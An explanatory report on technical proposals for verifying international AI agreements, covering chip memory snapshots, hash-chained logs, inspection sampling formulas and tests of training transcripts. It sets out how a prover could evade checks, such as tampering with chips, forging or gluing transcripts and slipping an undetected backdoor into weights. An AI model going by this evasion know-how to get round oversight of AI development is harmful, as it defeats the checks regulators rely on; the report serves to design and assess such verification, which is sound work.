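# Verification proposals for AI development, 2023–2026: from logging training runs to logging research agents

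## What verification has to show and the tools it uses

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement keeps its rules. Arms control treaties have depended on it for decades. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has worked out how governments might do the same for artificial intelligence, so that one state could check that another is not training a forbidden model or running forbidden experiments. The researchers are preparing for agreements that states may never make.

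*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verifiability as how far states can determine whether other states comply with an agreement, and argues that the agreement's political prospects can depend on it. This is because a government that restrains its own AI developers while a rival secretly carries on gives up an advantage and may still face the danger it wanted to avoid.

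*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, compares verifying AI training with monitoring uranium enrichment. The same types of centrifuge produce fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so inspectors need to know how the operator ran them. Similarly, the same AI chips can train a beneficial model or a dangerous one, and the two training runs differ at most in their code and data. Satellite photographs show neither, and companies guard both as trade secrets.

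### Prover and verifier

The field borrows two terms from computer security: the prover, which must show that it kept a rule, and the verifier, which checks. Under a national law, the prover would be a company and the verifier a regulator. Under a treaty, the prover would be a state, which answers for the companies on its territory, and the verifier could be another state or an international body. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier: the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects as a third party.

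Shavit assumes that the prover is willing to break the rule, but only if it can still look compliant afterwards. Much of the engineering follows from that assumption. Logs that the prover can secretly rewrite are therefore weak evidence of compliance. Refusing to open the logs counts against the prover, as it would in a financial audit.

The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier. A rival state that could inspect a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior, could also copy them. Verification schemes are therefore designed to show the verifier whether the prover has complied and reveal as little else as possible.

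All of this assumes that a prover has come forward. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a rogue academic with modest resources. The established developer fits the prover's role well, but a secret project does not, because the verifier must first discover it. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to do that.

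### Declared work and undeclared work

A verifier has to establish that declared work was as declared, and that no undeclared work took place. Baker and colleagues adapted this division from the IAEA, which asks whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Suppose a company declares that its cluster spent March training a medical model on permitted data. It could be cheating in any of these ways:

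- The cluster trained something else, and the declaration is false.
- The declaration is accurate, but the data contain material that the agreement forbids, and the company hopes that nobody looks.
- The cluster trained the medical model and also, in the hours left over, a second model that appears in no declaration.
- The company did the forbidden work in another building, which the verifier has never heard of.

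A prover that wants to cheat will choose the route where the verifier is least likely to notice, so Baker and colleagues judge an inspection regime by its weakest part. Because small violations along several routes can add up to a large one, they suggest setting a lower threshold for each route to leave a margin. Some rules need much less checking. To enforce a cap on how many chips a state owns, for example, the verifier only has to rule out hidden clusters and does not have to check what the known chips are computing.

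Random sampling can provide strong evidence that declarations are correct. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the chance of detecting false records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier properly checks *k* records chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance, regardless of how many records the cluster has produced.

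The formula covers only records that exist. A job that was never logged cannot appear in the sample, so completeness is the harder part to verify, because it requires evidence that something did not happen. Shavit proposes to show that a forbidden run did not happen partly by showing which runs did. Baker and colleagues build on this idea, which they call compute accounting. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the computation that the chips could have done in a month, little capacity remains for a forbidden job, but the verifier still needs to know about all the chips.

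Knowing what the chips did does not establish whether the rules allowed it. Cankaya and colleagues distinguish three steps: capturing evidence, replaying it to check whether it reproduces the recorded results, and judging compliance. Their own device only captures evidence. Many designs in this field cover just one of these steps, but readers can easily assume they cover all three.

### A day in a data center

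A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Shavit lists the run for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Inference is running a finished model to produce output, which doesn't change the weights.

AI research uses both training and inference. It consists of running many small experiments, a good part of them miniature training runs, and deciding what to try next. Deciding needs hardly any chips when people do it, but it becomes inference when a research agent does it. A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, runs or analyses AI experiments through tools, with little human input per step.

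The run that produces a released model is a small part of what a developer spends on research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates its share at three companies. It was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024 (roughly $500 million out of $5 billion), and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, their share of computation could be smaller than their share of spending. The estimates also have wide error bars and cover only three companies.

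*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, dedicated to a single language-model project. Most jobs were small, but a few large ones took most of the chip time. As the project moved from its first large training runs to repeated refinement, middle-sized jobs took a growing share.

A day on a cluster of that size might go like this. The training job is based on a workload that Konishi and colleagues designed their system for; the rest is invented.

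Thirty-two servers train a model with 70 billion weights for all 24 hours and save a copy of it every hour. Forty more run inference, using a finished model to write synthetic text for later training. A research agent uses the remaining 28, four of which run the agent itself. In the morning it reads the previous night's results, proposes twelve changes to the training method, writes the code and starts twelve experiments, each on one server for one hour. Nine of the ideas fail. The agent repeats the other three on four servers each for three hours, and by evening an engineer has a two-page summary to read.

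The experiments took 48 server-hours and the training job took 768. At the peak speed that Shavit assumes for an H100, 10^15 operations per second, this comes to about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP for the experiments and 2.2 × 10^22 for one day of training. The smaller amount is still significant. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, according to which about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or around 10^21 FLOP in total.

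A rule against large training runs concerns the 32 servers, while a rule against certain research concerns the fifteen experiments and the text in which the agent planned them. The two cases differ in size and purpose rather than in type of computation, because an experiment is often a small training run. Shavit's framework excludes small-scale training. Baker and colleagues set their threshold at thousands of high-end chips running for months, so even the whole 800-chip cluster in this example falls below it.

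### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

The designs combine a handful of standard tools from computer security.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can compute it, changing one character gives a different result, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the data. A prover can therefore commit to a piece of data without disclosing it. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector holds the hash of some model weights and can later demand the weights themselves. The prover cannot substitute other weights, because they would not match the hash.

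A hash chain applies this to a log by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it. The three lines below are from the imaginary cluster's log, with hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 09:00, experiment A starts on 8 chips | c4d9 | 5b2c |
| 18 | 09:40, experiment B starts on 256 chips | 5b2c | e071 |
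| 19 | 11:05, experiment B ends | e071 | 94ad |

The operator later changes 256 to 8 to make experiment B look small. Entry 18 now hashes to, say, 3fd8, but entry 19 still contains e071, so anyone who recomputes the chain sees the mismatch. Deleting entry 18 or swapping it with its neighbor also causes a mismatch.

The operator can also recompute the hashes for entry 19 and every later entry so that the chain is consistent again. This hides the change unless someone else already holds one of the later hashes. If the verifier received the hash 94ad on the evening of the original day, they can detect the fraud because the rewritten chain ends in a different value.

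Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) get the same effect in *Agent Flight Recorder*, a logging system for AI agents, by posting hashes to a public blockchain at intervals. In their tests, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and raised no false alarms. The paper acknowledges that the system protects events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that all events do, and that once an intruder controls the machine, new entries may be false when they are written. A hash chain therefore protects the history of a log, but other methods are needed to ensure that the log is true and complete.

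A digital signature ties a message to its sender. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The signature doesn't show that the message is true, but the sender can't later deny signing it. In one variant of Shavit's scheme, the chip itself signs a hash of the weights in its memory, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and resumes work only after the server confirms receipt.

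Attestation is a statement of which software or configuration a machine is running, signed with a key inside its hardware. It often builds on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Together they can let a remote verifier confirm that a chip is running an unmodified copy of the agreed logging software. The statement is reliable only if the key is protected. Shavit notes that a prover with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat these protections, so his scheme adds physical inspection of a sample of chips.

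A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor where a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read or alter what happens inside. Baker and colleagues discuss it under its industry name, Confidential Computing. Two parties encrypt their data so that only a particular program on particular hardware can decrypt it. Both can inspect the program's code beforehand, and the hardware runs the program and signs the result. A verifier could test a secret model with secret questions and learn only whether it passed. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a determined state, citing an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing technologies.

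### How far a design has come

Verification papers describe devices in the present tense whether or not anyone has built them, so this report labels each design in the following sections with one of four status levels.

- On paper: a description or specification exists, and nothing runs yet. The traffic-hashing device of Cankaya and colleagues belongs here. They expect a demonstration unit to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.
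- Software demonstration: somebody has written code for the central function and tested it, usually on a small scale. Agent Flight Recorder, with about 1,500 lines of Python and tests on synthetic workloads and real traces from a coding agent, is at this level.
- Hardware prototype: somebody has built a physical device or modified a chip and shown that it performs the function, outside routine use.
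- In production: the technology is in regular use, possibly for another purpose. Some forms of secure boot and Confidential Computing qualify, since chipmakers supply them for ordinary computer security.

The last level needs care because evidence that a function protects cloud customers from thieves does not show that it can withstand a chip owner backed by a government. Baker and colleagues judge that the chip-based and device-based methods in their survey could probably still be circumvented unless substantial further research is done.

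### The proposals in order

In March 2023 Shavit proposed logging the activity of AI chips, and later that year Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to test a developer's account of a training run. In 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers, and separately Kulp and colleagues, proposed building control functions into the chips. Wasil and colleagues surveyed the available methods that year, as did Scher and Thiergart. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues arranged such methods into six largely independent layers, from chip features to whistleblowers, and Harack and colleagues concluded that checks on data centers could be possible within a few years of serious effort. Scher and co-authors also drafted a treaty that year. In June 2026 Scher catalogued 28 mechanisms for restrictions on AI research itself, several of them not ready for use, and in September Bindschaedler and colleagues published their tamper-evident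 record of what an agent does.

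## Sampling chip memory to catch a large training run

Shavit's proposal of March 2023 is to copy a chip's memory at unexpected moments, as evidence of what the chip was doing. One chip's memory cannot hold all the weights of a large model, so the operator divides them among many chips. Each chip keeps one part, called a shard, and updates it after every training step, so its memory always contains a current piece of the model it is helping to train. In the example of the last section, 256 chips train a model with 70 billion weights. If they share a single copy of the model, each holds about 270 million weights.

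His proposal covered only the largest training runs. A government might cap the computation used to train a model, forbid certain training data such as code for cyberattacks, limit the share of training that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), or forbid models that score above a set level on a test. Checking such rules would require chips to log pieces of the models held in their memory, inspectors to examine a random sample of the chips, and supply-chain records to show which chips exist.

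### What the chip logs

The logging is the job of the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. In every clock cycle there is a small probability that the firmware interrupts the chip. When it does, the following happens:

1. The chip stops work for a moment.
2. It sends a copy of its shard to the ordinary processor that manages it, which saves the copy in storage that the prover controls.
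3. The firmware computes a hash of the same weights.
4. The firmware writes the hash into permanent memory on the chip, which no other software can change, or it has the chip sign the hash and send it to a server that the verifier trusts.

Keeping the hash on the chip suits data centers with no connection to outside networks.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because a prover that knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. Shavit assumes in his calculations that each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average. A run on 4,000 chips would then be interrupted every three and a half minutes, and because the chips work in step, the others may have to wait while one logs its snapshot. He therefore wants snapshots to be as infrequent as the inspections allow. He also considered letting a central server order fewer snapshots, but the prover could then swap the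 weights before passing the order on to the chip.

A prover could try to install firmware that logs nothing. Secure boot can prevent this if the chipmaker signs only versions that log. Nvidia has used a similar lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. If the chipmaker has previously signed versions that don't log, the chips must also block downgrades to them. The prover might still delay the update until shortly before an inspection, so chips may have to attest earlier that they have installed it. The chipmaker and prover could also collude to build in a back door, a concern Shavit raises for cases where the prover is a powerful state.

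The prover reports every logged hash to the verifier, along with hashes of a training transcript, a record detailed enough to re-run the training that produced the shard. The verifier cannot use the shard alone because it does not know the other shards or how many there are. Even small jobs need a transcript if they appear in a snapshot, because otherwise the verifier cannot tell whether a shard came from a small run or a large one.

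### What the inspector checks

After a forbidden run, the prover can either report the snapshots with a false transcript or leave them unreported. Inspections are meant to catch unreported snapshots, and the prover has to hide those on every chip that took part, because the verifier needs to find only one.

An inspector can travel to the data center, or the prover can remove the storage from the server and ship the rest to a neutral site. Shavit expects some provers to prefer shipping because it keeps inspectors out of their buildings. The inspector first checks the serial number to confirm that this is the chip the verifier picked and that the prover has not secretly sold it. The inspector then checks that the logged hashes match the prover's reports, and finally looks for signs of tampering. Shavit expects most attacks on a chip's protections to leave physical damage that an inspector would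 notice, especially if the chips have tamper-evident packaging.

Random sampling also needs a complete list of chips. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at the 14-nanometer scale or below, which efficient AI chips require. An international consortium of governments could therefore count chips where they are made, for example with cameras on key machines. The plants that cut and package the chips are less concentrated, so the chips would need secure transport between plants, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Once a chip reached its buyer, the consortium would enter its number in a directory of owners. Owners would have to report later sales and breakages, and an owner that claimed to have lost many chips could expect an investigation.

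### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips that inspectors have to examine in each monitoring period:

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × (*T*ₘ / *T*)

The values in the right-hand column are for a prover with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a training run of the size he projected for a model with a trillion weights.

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
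|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | 4.85 (the result) |
| *p* | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| *H* | Size of the run in FLOP | 1.27 × 10^26 |
| *a* | FLOP that one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| *T* | Length of the run in days | 365 |
| *C* | Chips that the prover owns | 100,000 |
| *f* | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
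| *T*ₘ | Length of a monitoring period in days | 30 |

To do 1.27 × 10^26 operations in a year, the prover needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, or about 4,030. This is 4.03 percent of its chips, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The inspector also needs that chip to have logged a snapshot. With one snapshot every ten days on average, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent. The chance that a single inspection exposes the run is the product of the two, or 3.83 percent.

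The rest of the calculation is the same as for false records in the last section, with chips in place of records. The chance that *k* inspections all miss the run is (1 − 0.0383)^*k*, which falls to 10 percent when *k* is 59. Spread over a year, 59 inspections come to 4.85 per 30-day period, or five in practice.

Shavit's table lists 60 inspections for this case because the exact result is slightly above 59 and he rounds up. The table's caption gives *T* as 30 days, but a 30-day run would need about 45 inspections a year. The numbers in the table fit a 365-day run with 30-day monitoring periods, which also agrees with his column for the number of chips needed to train each model in one year.

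The same table shows how quickly the work grows for smaller runs:

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for one year | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (PaLM, a Google model of 2022) | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
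| 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | not possible | 58 |

A run that needs ten chips out of 100,000 is hard to find by random sampling, so inspectors would have to examine about a quarter of the chips every year. A prover with 100,000 chips could not complete the largest run within a year.

The 90 percent figure applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold *H*. A snapshot from the first *H* operations doesn't prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped training right afterwards and stayed within the rule. Only later snapshots are incriminating, and a run that goes just over the threshold produces hardly any. In the worked case, inspectors can therefore be 90 percent confident of catching runs of at least 2.54 × 10^26 FLOP. The year in the formula is the time such a run spends on its second half. For the same confidence at 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, the verifier has to enter half that number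 as *H*, which raises the inspections to about 119 a year. Shavit thinks the verifier may be able to tolerate the gap, because less than doubling the computation improves a model only modestly.

The formula also assumes that every chip runs at its peak speed for the whole year. This is cautious, because slower chips make the run easier to find. At half the peak speed, the prover would need about 8,050 chips, and 29 inspections would be enough. Faster chips make the run harder to find. With chips three times as fast as the H100, the prover would need only about 1,340 for the same run, and the verifier would need about 180 inspections a year. Better algorithms also make runs harder to find, because they reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Shavit responds that the runs of greatest concern may be those near the frontier, which he expects to stay large enough to find with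 few samples.

### Ways to beat the sample

A prover that knows the formula might use fewer chips for longer. If it spreads the run in the worked case over two years, it needs half as many chips but faces twice as many rounds of inspections, so the chance of detection drops only from 90 to about 89.8 percent. Shavit calculated the effect for runs up to 100 times longer and found that the chance never fell by more than 5 percent.

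It could also use more chips to finish so quickly that many of them log nothing. With all 100,000 chips, the run would take about 15 days, and 77 percent of the chips would still log at least one snapshot. The chance that five inspections afterwards would all miss the run is less than one in a thousand. Using more chips doesn't help because the total chip time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots stays at about 147,000.

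Tampering is a more serious threat. If the prover tampers with all 4,030 chips, the formula still holds as long as inspectors recognize a tampered chip. If they recognized only half of them, the verifier would again need about 119 inspections a year. If the prover found an attack that left no trace, no number of inspections would be enough. The prover would have to make the chips log the weights of a harmless model, because switching off the logging would leave an empty log, which would look suspicious on a chip that should log about 36 snapshots a year.

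The likelihood of such an attack affects the result more than any number in the formula. Shavit's confidence in inspections depends on attacks damaging the chip. Baker and colleagues found several cases of individual researchers with small budgets getting past the hardware security of leading companies. A state would have far more resources, and it would own the chips.

### Inspectors for the whole world

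Several companies could split a forbidden training run between them, perhaps on their governments' orders. Each would contribute only a small fraction of its chips, so a verifier that audited just one company would probably find nothing. Shavit suggests that an international verifier could treat all provers as a single prover that owns every AI chip in the world.

In a footnote, he estimated how many inspectors this would take. He assumed 10 million chips worldwide, more than five times the 2022 stock, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year, or 2.3 percent of the total, to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

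The comparison makes the plan look feasible, but it assumes that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. Shavit calls this figure plausible, particularly if the chips are brought to a central site, but does not derive it from a trial. If a proper search for tampering took a full day per chip, the plan would need about four times as many inspectors. The estimate also leaves out the people and computers needed to check the training transcripts.

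The size of the smallest run to be caught matters even more. With the same chips, catching every run the size of GPT-3 would take about 7.3 million inspections a year and 7,300 inspectors. He therefore considered worldwide sampling feasible only for the largest runs.

### The limits of the design

By 2023 companies had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that the design requires. Governments may be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. Shavit hoped that they would matter less as newer chips outpaced them, but until then a verifier cannot reliably detect runs small enough to be done on them. In the worked case, 4,030 hidden chips with the speed of an H100 could do the whole run in a year without producing any log entries.

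Another problem is that the firmware has to know where the weights are in memory, which varies between training programs. The chip could log the areas that the prover says contain weights, along with a copy of the running program, and the verifier could later compare this program with the source code. Or a server that the verifier trusts could check and sign each program before the chip runs it, much as Apple approves apps for the iPhone. That is more intrusive, and it would affect every change to the training code. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still considered it difficult for on-chip logging to identify weights and data that a prover may have disguised.

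AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to tell whether it is training a neural network. He therefore accepted that owners would have to exempt some chips from logging until someone solved this problem. He also wanted exemptions for teaching and small-scale research, where compliance would be too burdensome. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the prover allows the verifier to monitor. This is a large concession, because a prover planning a forbidden run will want to use the exempt chips. He proposed that verifiers use their leverage to bring more chips under monitoring over time.

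He deliberately left out small training runs, which people can do on a few consumer graphics cards. Some of the resulting models could be dangerous, and his example is computer vision for terrorist drones. But to enforce rules on such runs through hardware, governments would have to monitor people's personal computers, which he considered unacceptable. The design also cannot stop a forbidden model from spreading once someone has trained it, because others can copy the weights without detection and run them on consumer hardware.

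This approach assumes that the most capable, and so the most dangerous, models will continue to need large training runs, which Shavit acknowledged was a matter of intense disagreement. It also assumes that large runs will continue to need data-center chips, which exchange data much faster than consumer cards. Nvidia's H100 exchanges 900 gigabytes per second, against 64 for its RTX 4090. Researchers had already begun to train models over slow connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that by April 2026 startups had trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Spreading a run over consumer cards defeats the snapshots, though spreading it over several data centers does not, as long as all the chips log.

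### Snapshots of inference

Shavit writes about training, but a footnote describes inference as a straightforward case. Firmware could take snapshots of a running model's weights, and the verifier could check them later in a similar way. Inference does not change the weights, so each snapshot should match part of a finished model that the prover has declared.

Snapshots of the weights in a chip's memory could reveal that the chip was running an undeclared model, or that a chip reserved for inference was being used for training. They would not reveal users' prompts or the model's answers, because they contain only weights. For a research agent, a verifier could learn which model was doing the work but not which experiments the agent planned.

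### Whether anyone has built it

Shavit presented snapshot logging as a high-level design with open problems, and there appears to be no published implementation on real AI chips. A year later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed combining hashed snapshots with training transcripts among its research questions.

The H100 already has some of the components. Ansari describes its secure boot, attestation and keys that Nvidia builds in during manufacture. But Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no built-in function for sealed logging, meaning a log that the owner cannot alter, and that someone who controls the host computer can reset or forge the chip's activity counters. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)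 that the H100 appears to have protection against reverting to older firmware, but that it is probably not secure enough.

Ansari classifies the firmware snapshots and the methods for checking transcripts as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a related experiment on a real chip, which measured the chip's supply current rather than the contents of its memory.

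Scher and Thiergart estimated that on-chip weight logging would take one to five years, with low confidence and on what they call very optimistic assumptions. The only earlier work they cite for it is Shavit's paper. They add that logging is probably worth trying on existing chips, even though strong chip security would make it more useful. Ansari cites 18 months to four years of development for a group of immature mechanisms that includes proofs of training, followed by another four years before enough chips in use have the new functions.

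## Re-running logged work to check what it was

A hash in a chip's log shows that the chip held certain weights at a certain time, but not how the prover produced them. To find out, the verifier needs the training transcript, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of the full weights from regular intervals). The settings include the random seed, the number from which a computer derives all its random choices.

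Shavit expects this to work because the data and settings almost completely determine the weights. Even with every weight rounded to a single bit, a shard has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, so an unrelated training run would practically never produce the same shard. If re-running the transcript produces the logged shard, the verifier can read from the transcript how much computation the run used and what the data contained.

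The obvious check is to repeat the whole run and compare the results. Shavit gives four reasons why this fails:

- It costs as much computation as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government would have to spend as much on audits as all AI developers together spend on training.
- Two runs with the same data and settings gradually drift apart, because chips introduce small numerical differences.
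- The prover doesn't want to reveal its data, weights and settings.
- The prover may be able to invent a second transcript that leads to the same weights. In the crudest version, it claims that the snapshot shows the random starting weights and that training had not yet begun.

### Re-running a few segments

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) instead proposed a way for a developer to prove that it had trained a model, for example in a dispute over ownership. The developer records the weights during training, the data used for each change to them, hashes of those data, and the settings. A thief who has copied only the finished model lacks this record.

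The verifier checks that the starting weights look random and then picks a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints. For each pair, it starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the later one. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition for a valid record compactly:

*d*(*θ*ᵢ₊₁, *g*(*θ*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ *ε*

Here *θ*ᵢ is a checkpoint, *x*ᵢ the data that follow it, *g* the training procedure, *d* a measure of distance between two sets of weights, and *ε* the tolerance. Every re-run starts from a recorded checkpoint, so numerical differences can build up over only one segment, and the tolerance allows for those that remain. Checking only a few segments reduces the computation needed, but the verifier still sees the data and the weights.

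Proof-of-Learning was demonstrated in software, and then other researchers found ways to forge the records. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) is one of the papers on these attacks. A forger can choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model. A forger can also reorder the training data, or alter it slightly, so that each step moves the weights in the desired direction.

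### When the prover has the real transcript

Verifying compliance with a treaty is harder than settling an ownership dispute. A thief in an ownership dispute has no transcript and gains nothing if forging one costs more than training the model. A state that has secretly broken a rule has the true transcript and might be willing to pay twice the cost of the run to hide what it did. Shavit calls this problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A good solution would let the verifier check a transcript quickly and make forging one so slow that no prover could do it in practice. Shavit had no method that provably achieves this, but he suggested several ways to make forgery harder.

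The verifier could require the prover to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known program. This would stop the prover from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. The chip could also log a hash of the data and settings before training begins. The prover does not yet know what the weights will be when the chip takes a snapshot, so it cannot prepare a false transcript that ends in those weights. Finally, the verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The prover would then have to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests the transcript must pass.

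To keep the prover's data and weights secret, Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that is cut off from outside networks. The prover loads the real data and weights into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes that the verifier already holds, re-runs some segments, and reports whether the transcript passed. The same cluster can test whether the run complied with the rules. It has to be able to reproduce the prover's training, and Shavit expects such clusters to be difficult to maintain. The prover also has to store every checkpoint until the inspection, and each one may take up terabytes. Shavit's version has not been implemented.

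### Testing transcripts on GPT-2

Choi and colleagues turned some of these ideas into tests and tried them on real models. Their problem, proof of training data, is narrower than Shavit's because it does not cover all the training settings. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, for which the research group EleutherAI had published the checkpoints and the exact order of the training data.

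They defend against forged starting weights and reordered data by deriving the random seed from the data. The prover hashes every item in the dataset, adds a random number of its choice, and hashes the whole list again. The result determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in a document changes both, so a forger can't adjust the data to steer training towards a chosen result.

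The main new test uses memorization. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and held-out text is text that the prover did not use for training. If the loss is 3.3 on held-out text and 3.1 on the passage, *M* is 0.2. On average, *M* is highest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the passage and then slowly declines. An invented checkpoint lacks this peak. The verifier needs only about 1 percent of the data to see the pattern and doesn't have to train anything.

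A similar test estimates how much of the reported data the prover skipped. The verifier measures how much *M* rose for each passage during a segment and finds the threshold that a tenth of held-out passages fall below. Skipped passages should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should also fall below it. If 5 percent of the reported passages are below the threshold, the prover can have skipped at most half of the reported data.

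The verifier also measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints, since a sudden jump is suspicious. It then re-runs the suspicious segments and a few random ones. Without the re-runs, the new tests use 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training. The verifier computes the loss on four samples, each 1 percent of the size of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step (4 × 0.01 × 1/3 = 0.013). Re-running one of the 18 segments of the GPT-2 run would add another 5.6 percent.

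| False transcript | What the prover does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the beginning of one run to the end of another, to hide how the other run began | Caught: the weights jump, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Interpolation | Fills that jump with checkpoints averaged from the two ends | Caught: the invented checkpoints fail the memorization test |
| Subtraction | Skips 5, 50 or 95 percent of the reported data | The skipped-data test flags the segment, and a re-run can confirm it |
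| Addition in one segment | Secretly trains on 50 percent more web text, or 5 percent of program code | The memorization test misses it, but the weight change and a re-run expose it |
| Small additions in a few segments | Adds a modest amount of hidden data | Missed |
| Small edits to the weights | Inserts a backdoor, a hidden trigger for forbidden behavior | Missed |

The memorization test cannot find added data because the verifier doesn't have that data. A prover can also skip some reported data and train on the same amount of hidden data instead, which keeps the weight change normal. The verifier then has to rely on the skipped-data test or on happening to re-run an altered segment. Any re-run would reveal the change if the prover altered every segment, but two random re-runs would have a one in nine chance of finding it if the prover altered only one of the 18 and left no visible jump.

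These results are more encouraging for rules about the amount of training than for rules about its content. A prover hiding half of a large run has to falsify much of the transcript, but the tests could miss a small collection of forbidden texts, such as code for cyberattacks.

The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training. Nobody can fix the order of data that don't exist yet, and Shavit's proposal to log a hash in advance has the same problem. This gap is serious because one of his example rules would limit the share of reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues can handle data that arrive in large batches by deriving a new seed for each batch.

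The prover in their scheme has to show the verifier its data, weights and code. They leave secrecy to future work and suggest using a trusted cluster like Shavit's. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists the related problem of proving that a developer did not use a particular dataset, which was also open in 2024.

The tests are a small-scale software demonstration. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP (by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token), roughly 50,000 times less than GPT-3. Memorization became clearer in larger models, which is promising, but it seemed weaker towards the end of training.

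### Checking a model's answers

Inference leaves no checkpoints to compare, so the verifier has to check the output. A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software chooses one with some randomness that depends on a seed. The same weights, prompt and seed should therefore give the same answer, but in practice they often don't.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. On an AI chip, the order of additions depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token is then computed from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues,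 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, although the software always took the token with the highest score.

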